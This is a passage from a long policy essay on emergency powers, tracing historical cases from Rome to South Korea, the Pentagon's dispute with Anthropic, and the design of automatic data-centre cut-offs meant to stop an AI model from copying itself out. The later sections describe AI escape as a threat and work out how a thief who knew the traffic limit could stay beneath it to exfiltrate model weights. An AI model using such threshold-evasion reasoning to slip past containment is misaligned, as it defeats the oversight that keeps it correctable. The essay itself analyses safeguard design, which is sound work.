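| France, 2015–17 | The cabinet, for 12 days | The cabinet, or parliament by not renewing it | Almost two years | Six extensions, then a permanent law with similar powers |
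| US National Emergencies Act, since 1976 | The president | The president, or Congress if it can overcome a veto | One year, renewable without limit | Roughly fifty emergencies in force in 2025 |
| South Korea, 2024 | The president | The president, or a majority of the National Assembly | Six hours | Legislators voted it down, and the president lost office |

The selection is biased because emergencies tend to become famous when they go wrong. Few people outside a country remember a flood that its government handled under a two-week decree.

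### Rome and Weimar

In Rome, the consul who declared an emergency gave the power to someone else, a dictator, who had a stated task and at most six months to complete it. The record of ninety dictatorships is a little less impressive than it sounds, since many dictators had only a minor job, such as holding an election, and the accounts of the earliest ones come from historians who lived centuries later. The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after taking the city with an army, and had no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit probably worked only as long as soldiers would have refused to follow a dictator against the state.

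A legislature's right to cancel emergency decrees is a weak check if the president can dissolve the legislature. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency measures, but he had to tell the Reichstag, the parliament, at once, and a simple majority there could cancel them. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times, in several cases against real uprisings, and the republic survived. But another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930, after the Reichstag cancelled a decree that imposed the government's budget, President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. The Reichstag sat on 94 days in 1930 and on only 13 in 1932. In February 1933, after a fire at the Reichstag building, Hitler's government had Hindenburg suspend basic rights under Article 48, and that decree stayed in force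 until 1945.

### Renewal votes in India and France

Indira Gandhi's emergency began on the night of 25 June 1975, two weeks after a court had annulled her election to parliament. The president signed the proclamation on her advice, and her cabinet heard about it the next morning. Parliament had to approve it within two months, and did so while many opposition members were in jail. After that, the emergency could continue without another vote. The emergency declared during the 1971 war with Pakistan was also still in force because nobody had ended it.

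Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and the next parliament rewrote the clause. The cabinet must now give its advice in writing. Both houses must approve an emergency within a month, by two-thirds of those voting, and renew their approval every six months. A tenth of the lower house can demand a sitting to consider ending it. India has not declared a national emergency since, which is encouraging, but governments have found other methods. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government used formal emergency powers in opposition-governed states and issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

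France's experience shows that renewal votes may do little to restrain emergency powers. The cabinet declared an emergency during the Paris attacks of November 2015, under a 1955 law that requires parliament's approval to extend an emergency beyond 12 days. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency five more times, and before it ended in November 2017, a new statute made milder versions of several powers permanent. Within weeks of the attacks, the police put 24 environmental activists under house arrest before a climate conference, although the attackers had no connection to the climate movement. The law did not limit the powers to people connected with the attacks.

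Article 16 of the French Constitution let President de Gaulle take full powers without a vote. He did so in April 1961 in response to a revolt by generals in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. A 2008 amendment requires the Constitutional Council to review any use of Article 16 after 60 days and say publicly whether the conditions for it still exist.

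### American emergencies that do not end

Ackerman thought the National Emergencies Act needed radical revision. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a short notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year. The article *Permanent Emergency* calls this an "exit problem", because emergency laws specify in detail who can declare an emergency but not how it should end.

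In 1976, Congress created a better way to end emergencies by letting a majority of both houses do so without the president's signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress cannot take back delegated power in this way, so Congress changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. When President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, both houses voted to end it. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

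The count of fifty emergencies overstates the abuse. Most support sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and Congress would probably approve many of them if it had to vote. Still, the label "emergency" means little when it covers a policy that has lasted 47 years.

### Six hours in Seoul

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathizing with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, although the constitution gives martial law no power over the legislature.

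Under the constitution, the president must also lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. There were 300 members, so the opposition needed 151 of them in the building. Police had closed the gates, and some legislators climbed the fence. Special forces broke windows to get in, while staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon agreed to lift martial law.

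The rule worked because it was simple. It required 151 votes, and the president could not veto the result or dissolve the Assembly. But its success also depended on luck. The troops were reluctant to use force, and the phone and internet networks stayed up, so legislators learned where to go and citizens came to block the soldiers. If Yoon had cut communications first, the vote might have come much later or not at all.

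The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using his security staff to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon had called 11 ministers to his office, and several testified that he simply informed them of his decision. Nine others were summoned too late or not at all. The duty to consult the cabinet did not stop him that night, but breaching it gave the courts clear grounds to punish him.

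In a separate case, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In late November the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on a charge of lying under oath about how he had summoned the cabinet (Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges*, 2026).

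The drone case matters most for emergency triggers. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. A leader who wanted a pretext for an AI emergency might not need to provoke anyone, because computer logs that only the government had seen could be enough.

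### What the statistics can show

Case studies can't show how common abuse is. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 emergency declarations from around the world and compared what each government did with what its constitution allowed. They classed 115, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies declared over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those declared over natural disasters.

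They also separately examined 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful emergencies were more common in countries whose constitutions allowed more grounds for declaring one. Governments may be tempted to declare more emergencies when they have more grounds for doing so, which supports keeping the triggers narrow.

Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. This is only weak evidence that such checks fail to make people safer, because a constitution that requires more approvals can be broken in more ways. By this measure, a dictator whose constitution requires nothing can never act unlawfully.

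In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt describe an index they built to compare emergency powers across countries and over time. It adds up six components of the authority a constitution gives the government. In a study of natural disasters, they found that basic rights suffered more afterwards where emergencies were easier to declare. Emergencies are also hard to count. For 1996 to 2004, an earlier study found 35 countries that declared at least one, while Bjørnskov and Voigt found 49.

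In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk in some period were 5 in 100, this would raise it to about 8 in 100. A later version of the paper put the increase at 75 per cent.

The difficulty is that weak democracies may declare more emergencies and also decline more often for other reasons. Suppose we observe 100 weak democracies and 100 strong ones for a year. Each weak one has a 20 per cent chance of declining and each strong one a 2 per cent chance, whether or not it declares an emergency. Fifty of the weak ones and ten of the strong ones declare an emergency.

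| | Countries | Expected declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an emergency | 50 weak, 10 strong | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 | 17% |
| Without an emergency | 50 weak, 90 strong | 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 | 8.4% |

Democratic decline is twice as common in countries with an emergency, although the emergencies did not cause it. A president who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as the first step, and a recession or a war could cause both the emergency and the decline. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only for differences that someone has measured, which do not include a leader's private intentions.

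Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge part of this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The correlation is a good reason to watch a government that declares an emergency, but it is weak evidence that the clause itself does harm. Better evidence would come from countries that changed their rules and then faced similar crises. India before and after 1978 is one such case, but a single case is limited evidence.

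### Tariffs under an emergency law

President Trump's disputed tariffs of 2025 relied on a standing emergency power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, whose drafters had probably not expected that use. No president had used the act for tariffs before. In February he put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and taxed imports from almost every country.

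The government argued that the act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, that a tariff is a way of regulating them, and that judges should not second-guess the president's decision that an emergency exists. Importers and several states replied that the act never mentions tariffs and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. They added that a deficit that had lasted for decades could hardly be the "unusual and extraordinary threat" the act requires.

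Congress did little in the meantime. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote on ending an emergency within a set number of calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for the first tariff emergencies, so the deadline never arrived.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Court considered only what the act allows a president to do in an emergency, which judges find much easier to decide than whether an emergency exists. It did not decide whether the trade deficit was one. A list of permitted measures may therefore restrain an official better than a careful definition of the crisis. The same day, the president turned to a 1974 trade law, which limits temporary tariffs to 15 per cent and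 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second dispute began as a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use another law to make it provide the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March it became the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

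The Pentagon had used two statutes with similar wording, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But the Pentagon's whole justification for the three measures Anthropic challenged was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The main concern in it was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to models the Pentagon had already deployed. The judge also found no urgency that could excuse the government's failure to hear Anthropic first.

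Defending the government, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two judges at a hearing in the second case stressed that AI models are unpredictable and hard to inspect. This concern is real, but it applies to every company's models.

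In September those two judges upheld the designation under the other statute, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

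The second statute lets the secretary skip the usual notice when national security is urgently at stake. In April the same court had said that what counts as urgent enough was a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The timetable makes the claim of urgency doubtful. The two sides had exchanged drafts for almost three months, and the Pentagon then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The government could answer that it needed to stop adding Claude to new systems at once, even if removing it from old ones took longer. But it would still have had time to notify Anthropic and read its reply.

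On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

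Whoever wins, Hegseth used a standing security power as a bargaining threat when he set his deadline, and a secretary could do the same under the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What an AI emergency power could copy

The cases suggest that the person who decides whether there is an emergency should not be the person who gets the power. Hegseth negotiated the contract, judged the risk and decided that the matter was urgent. For AI, a technical body outside the department could check the evidence. The first order could take effect at once and lapse after 24 hours unless that body confirmed that the incident had happened.

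Automatic expiry is also associated with restraint, though less reliably. It worked in Rome, but France extended its emergency six times, and the US president can renew an emergency alone. An expiry date is useful only if someone other than the holder of the power must approve the renewal. Ackerman's rising majorities are one way to make that approval harder to get. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date.

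South Korea's clause, under which a majority of legislators can end the emergency, is the best of the seven, but the United States cannot copy it directly because of the 1983 ruling. Congress could get nearly the same result with an automatic lapse like Ackerman's. A president would then need a majority in each house to keep the power, and a veto would not help.

Legislators also have to be able to meet. A president cannot dissolve Congress as Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, but an AI emergency order might shut down the networks that members use to call one another and learn what has happened. The law should exempt those networks or provide a backup that the executive does not control.

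None of this would stop an abusive order that lasts an hour. Yoon's lasted only six, but his conviction afterwards may deter the next president. The courts could convict him partly because they had a proclamation to examine and ministers to question. After a false AI emergency, the equivalent evidence would be the original logs, so the law should require a copy that the official who gave the order cannot alter or delete.

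## Who decides when the emergency response is automatic

The judges in Yoon's case had an order to examine, but nobody gives an order when software disconnects a data centre because a measurement has crossed a limit. A decisionist will answer that people still decided, only earlier and with less attention. Schmitt reserved for the sovereign the decisions on whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. On this view, the people who set the threshold and chose the response have already made both decisions, and they may be engineers whom no voter has heard of. Even people who think little of Schmitt should answer this objection, because the settings look technical and few legislators will ask about them.

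### The choices inside one cut-off

Suppose a law requires a large data centre to install an automatic cut-off to stop an AI model from copying itself elsewhere or a thief from copying it. Network equipment measures how much data the machines running AI models send to addresses outside an approved list. If they send more than 100 gigabytes in any ten minutes, software disconnects them from the internet but leaves their power on. Hospitals' connections are exempt. The disconnected machines stay offline until the centre's duty manager allows them to reconnect.

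| Design choice | Setting in the example | Political question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Volume of outgoing data | Whose traffic may someone monitor, and which dangers will go unmeasured? |
| Approved list | Addresses the centre has cleared | Which customers may move large files freely, and who can turn a newcomer down? |
| Threshold | 100 gigabytes in ten minutes | How many needless disconnections should customers accept to stop one real escape? |
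| Action | Disconnect, with the power on | Should the loss fall on customers or on the people a model might harm? |
| Exemptions | Hospitals | Whose work is essential, and who has the influence to get an exemption? |
| Override | The duty manager | Should a company that loses money every minute judge whether the danger is over? |
| Duration | Until release | If nobody acts, should the service stay off or come back? |
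| Updates | Not stated, so presumably the supplier | Who may change any of these settings without a vote? |

Whether an automatic cut-off stops a theft can depend on the limit that triggers it. A one-terabyte model crossing a ten-gigabit-per-second link moves at 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a limit of 100 gigabytes in ten minutes would trigger the cut-off after 80 seconds, with a tenth of the model already stolen. A thief who knew the limit could stay just below it and finish in about 100 minutes. Lowering the limit to 10 gigabytes would stretch the theft to nearly 17 hours, but some customers' ordinary backups would then trigger the cut-off. A limit of one terabyte in ten minutes would never be reached, because the link can carry only 750 gigabytes in that time. Legislators who vote for a cut-off but let someone else set the limit could therefore get one that never operates.

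The exemption protects patients but also weakens containment, because a model running on a hospital's exempt machines could use them to escape.

### From the front desk to the software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the same shift in Dutch government offices. Officials who awarded student grants used to know the applicants and judge each one individually. A department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody with a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and after 1986 most of the staff only typed in forms. Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning. Then cameras and software began to issue fixed fines, and prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine on the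 grounds that a road sign had been missing.

System designers and legal staff took over the job of deciding what the vague words in the law meant. Bovens and Zouridis compare this work to "the drafting and composing of the rules themselves". For example, the designers of the grant software built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The change had benefits, since officials could no longer let their biases affect a decision, for instance by noticing who had a car. But nobody could bend the software's rules either, which made decisions arbitrary in a different way.

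Later research supports only part of the thesis. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that inspectors who had to use such software still found ways to protect their freedom of judgment. *Automating street‐level discretion* (Northcott, 2025) found that front-line workers have various strategies for resisting it. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina) reviewed 21 empirical studies and classed employment services as the only sector where discretion had moved mainly to the design stage. Even there, Portuguese staff relied largely on their own judgment. Police officials kept nearly all of their discretion. The review includes just one study of policing and one of courts, and it mostly covers routine administration, so its findings may not apply to emergency shutdowns.

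The most detailed test comes from Poland, where employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compares the software with the statute behind it, which required only that the help be appropriate to each person's needs. The labour ministry finished a first version of the algorithm in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute. The ministry adjusted the formula so that 60 per cent of people would land in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the others. In 2015 it quietly changed the shares to 70 and 15 per cent, which affected hundreds of thousands of people. Staff could correct the result but did so in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

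As Bovens and Zouridis predicted, front-desk staff no longer made the decisions, but the ministry, not the programmers, made most of the important ones. The same could happen under an AI emergency law. A government department that uses the system's settings to decide what parliament left vague is a bigger worry than a programmer who slips in a private opinion.

### The DAO

In 2016 the founders of an investment fund called The DAO tried to make code the final authority over its money. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any other description of the fund. The DAO ran as a *smart contract*, a program that makes payments automatically when certain conditions are met, though its investors still chose which projects to fund. It used Ethereum, a public *blockchain* (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly) whose currency is called ether. The fund opened on 30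 April, according to the AI Incident Database, and raised about $150 million in 28 days.

The attack came on 17 June, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before updating the balance, so a customer can withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $55 million, or roughly 30 per cent of what the fund had raised.

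The code included a procedure for upgrades but no way to get the ether back. In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether was legitimately theirs because the code had allowed the withdrawals. Some people in the Ethereum community agreed that nobody should intervene. Others wanted to freeze the fund, or to carry out a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's own rules that older versions of the software cannot follow. The fork would move all the fund's ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. Meanwhile, Fortune (2016) reported that friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood had taken some of the money back.

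The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Eighty-nine per cent of the miners, whose computers add transactions to the record, supported it. The other 11 per cent kept the old record going as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic. A poll beforehand had reached only about 5 per cent of ether holders.

Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, interpret these events through the quarrel between Schmitt and Kelsen. Kelsen tied a law's validity to its enactment, not its content. Similarly, a blockchain's computers accept any transaction that follows the protocol, including a thief's. Schmitt objected that under this view of law "the machine now runs by itself", with no place for a sovereign. Reijers and colleagues argue that the attack revealed a sovereign in Ethereum. Its core developers and the Ethereum Foundation treated the attack as an emergency,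 discussed the options partly in private, got exchanges to halt trading and set the terms of the poll. On this reading, the people who installed the new software only approved a decision that others had already made.

This argument is convincing about the first days but goes too far about the fork. The developers could not install software on other people's computers, so they depended on voluntary adoption in a way that Schmitt's sovereign does not. The miners who refused the update kept the old record going.

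The DAO is also poor evidence against preparing for emergencies, because its founders had barely prepared. Reijers and colleagues point out that, unlike modern democracies, the Ethereum community had no rules about who could act in an emergency or for how long. But a 28-day holding period, written into the code beforehand, kept the attacker from spending the ether immediately. This gave the community weeks to argue over a response and, according to the AI Incident Database, made the fork much easier.

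### Ordinary lawmaking or a hidden exception

Legislators often set numbers with serious consequences, such as speed limits, without being called sovereign dictators. If a parliament debates the cut-off's threshold in public, and if courts can review it and the next parliament can change it, then setting the threshold is ordinary lawmaking. Bovens and Zouridis' own analysis supports this view, since they treat the designers' power mainly as a problem of political accountability. Putri and Syahrina cite Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, where the law is so strict that only the people who write it have any discretion. For a cut-off with eight settings, legislators could write a law that leaves almost as little discretion to anyone else.

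Judicial review may achieve less than this reply assumes. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a program that American disability examiners have to use, which takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation that judges later read. If the software closes off a line of inquiry, the judges see no trace of it. A cut-off's log would likewise show the traffic that crossed the threshold, but not which sensors the designers had decided against installing. Sometimes even the rules are hard to find. Zouridis and colleagues studied the Dutch systems for child benefit, where software handled 77 per cent of cases, and income tax, where it handled about 90 per cent, and found that IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code. Reviewers would therefore need the design documents for a cut-off, including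 the options its designers rejected.

Another reply is that Schmitt's sovereign judges a particular emergency as it happens, free of existing norms, while a designer works on general cases months earlier without knowing whom the rule will affect. This difference is real but smaller for AI than for speeding, because few companies train the largest models, and anyone drafting a threshold or an exemption can probably name the firms it will affect. The Polish ministry did not know which people would end up in each group, but it had fixed the size of each group. Still, setting a general threshold does not let anyone pick out an enemy after the crisis has begun, which is what people most fear from an emergency ruler.

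Neither reply helps when the emergency does not set off the trigger. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that taking discretion away from officials stops them from adapting to novel situations. Automation does not resolve Schmitt's hardest case, because an attack that sends very little data would never reach the 100-gigabyte cut-off, and somebody would still have to decide what to do.

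### Who can switch it off

A decisionist can accept all this about thresholds and still ask who can override the system. For Schmitt, the sovereign also decides when conditions are normal again, and in the example the duty manager makes that decision. If the manager's button were removed, others could still override the system. The data centre's owner could bypass the cut-off with a cable, and the supplier could disable it with an update. Myers, in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, points out that people could also change the code of Ethereum itself, on which The DAO ran. The slogan "code is law" therefore could not settle which code should prevail. Even the Soviet Perimeter system apparently left the last step to officers in a bunker.

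The decisionist is right that somebody always has the last word, but having it does not make a duty manager a sovereign. Like the scorer in Hart's account of games, the manager can make a final decision that is wrong. The company can then dismiss the manager, and a regulator can fine the company. An override that leaves no trace is much more dangerous, because nobody can hold its user to account. The law should therefore require two people from different organizations to approve any release or change of settings, and require a record that neither of them can erase.

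Bovens and Zouridis proposed outside supervision of the software, public access to its decision rules, and hardship clauses for cases its designers had missed. For a cut-off, a hardship clause could let a clinic that isn't on the exempt list phone someone who can reconnect it.

### Mistakes, sabotage and blame

False triggers do political as well as practical damage. After customers' backups have tripped the device and taken the whole centre offline a few times, the company will press for a higher limit, or its staff will quietly bypass the device. The threshold in use may then be far from the one legislators approved.

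An enemy could also trigger the cut-off on purpose, even without being able to break into the data centre, to shut down a rival's service or one that a government relies on. Requiring a second sensor of a different kind to confirm the danger makes this harder but adds some delay. Insiders can distort the data too. In one American child-welfare system that Putri and Syahrina describe, caseworkers altered the scores they entered to increase payments for foster care.

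The person on duty may get the blame for a decision they did not really make. Putri and Syahrina report that officials in the Swedish employment service formally make the final decision but face strong restrictions on departing from the software's recommendation. In a study of courts, paralegals correctly identified judges' decisions 67 per cent of the time without software and only 48 per cent of the time with it. A duty manager woken at two in the morning by a software warning may do no better. Waiting is also safer for the manager's career, because people will remember who released a model that then escaped. The body that set the threshold should answer for a false trigger, and the manager should answer only for what they had the time and information to check.

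### Three designs compared

The table shows three designs applied to the one-terabyte model. In each case, the equipment detects the copying after 80 seconds, and without a disconnection the copying would finish 12 minutes later.

| Design | If the escape is real | If it is a false alarm | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action with human release | Copying stops after 80 seconds | Customers stay offline until the manager is satisfied | Whoever may release the machines |
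| Human action with automatic expiry after an hour | Copying stops in time only if an engineer acts within 12 minutes of the alert | No disruption if the engineer spots the mistake, otherwise up to an hour | The engineer, then whoever may renew the order |
| Automatic action for an hour with no override | Copying stops after 80 seconds but can resume an hour later | Customers stay offline for the full hour, even after everyone knows it was a mistake | Whoever set the rule, unless someone bypasses it |

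Automatic action with human release is the best of the three for disconnecting machines. OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin their shutdown in July, so 12 minutes is very little time, and a disconnection is easy to undo. The main weakness is that a manager may never dare to release anything. The law could require a decision with reasons within an hour, and pass the matter to a second person if the manager missed the deadline. The power to release would be safer with an engineer at an independent technical body than with the company, which profits from reopening, or with a minister, who may gain from keeping the service shut.

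Harsher measures, such as suspending a service across a whole country, are better ordered by a named official and set to expire automatically. A mistake would do far more harm, and there would usually be more time to think. A court could also question the official afterwards.

An advantage of a cut-off with no override is that nobody can get it lifted by bribing or bullying the person in charge. But if the model resumed copying each time it was reconnected, another 100 gigabytes would get out every time, and the copy would be complete in a little over nine hours. A ban on overrides should therefore stop people only from ending the cut-off early, and leave them free to extend it or shut the model down. This design is best for pauses so short that a false alarm does little harm, as with trading halts.

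### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about words. If every choice that affects an emergency counts as a decision on the exception, the decisionist's claim is true by definition, but it then gives no reason to prefer one design to another.

Other parts can be tested against evidence. Researchers could take a working cut-off and trace each setting to the person who chose it, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur did for the Polish software. If the important settings came from a statute or a published rule, and later changes followed the same procedure, this could fairly be called ordinary lawmaking. If they came from a supplier's defaults or an unannounced update, the decisionist would be right about who held the power.

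Regulators could test overrides separately by collecting the records of every override at many data centres over several years. Reviewers who had not been told how each case turned out could then judge whether the operator had followed the written criteria. If operators often departed from the criteria and no court or regulator could correct them, that would support Schmitt. Companies could also run drills with real and false triggers in random order. If managers released the machines equally often after both kinds of trigger, or never released them at all, human release would be a formality.

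Crises for which nobody had written a rule would be harder to study. Investigators would have to record who took charge, on what authority, and whether that person later accepted someone else's judgment. Ethereum's developers took charge without formal authority, but they still needed the miners to agree. If people who improvise usually need such agreement, or later submit to a court or a vote, then even an unforeseen emergency does not require a sovereign of Schmitt's kind.
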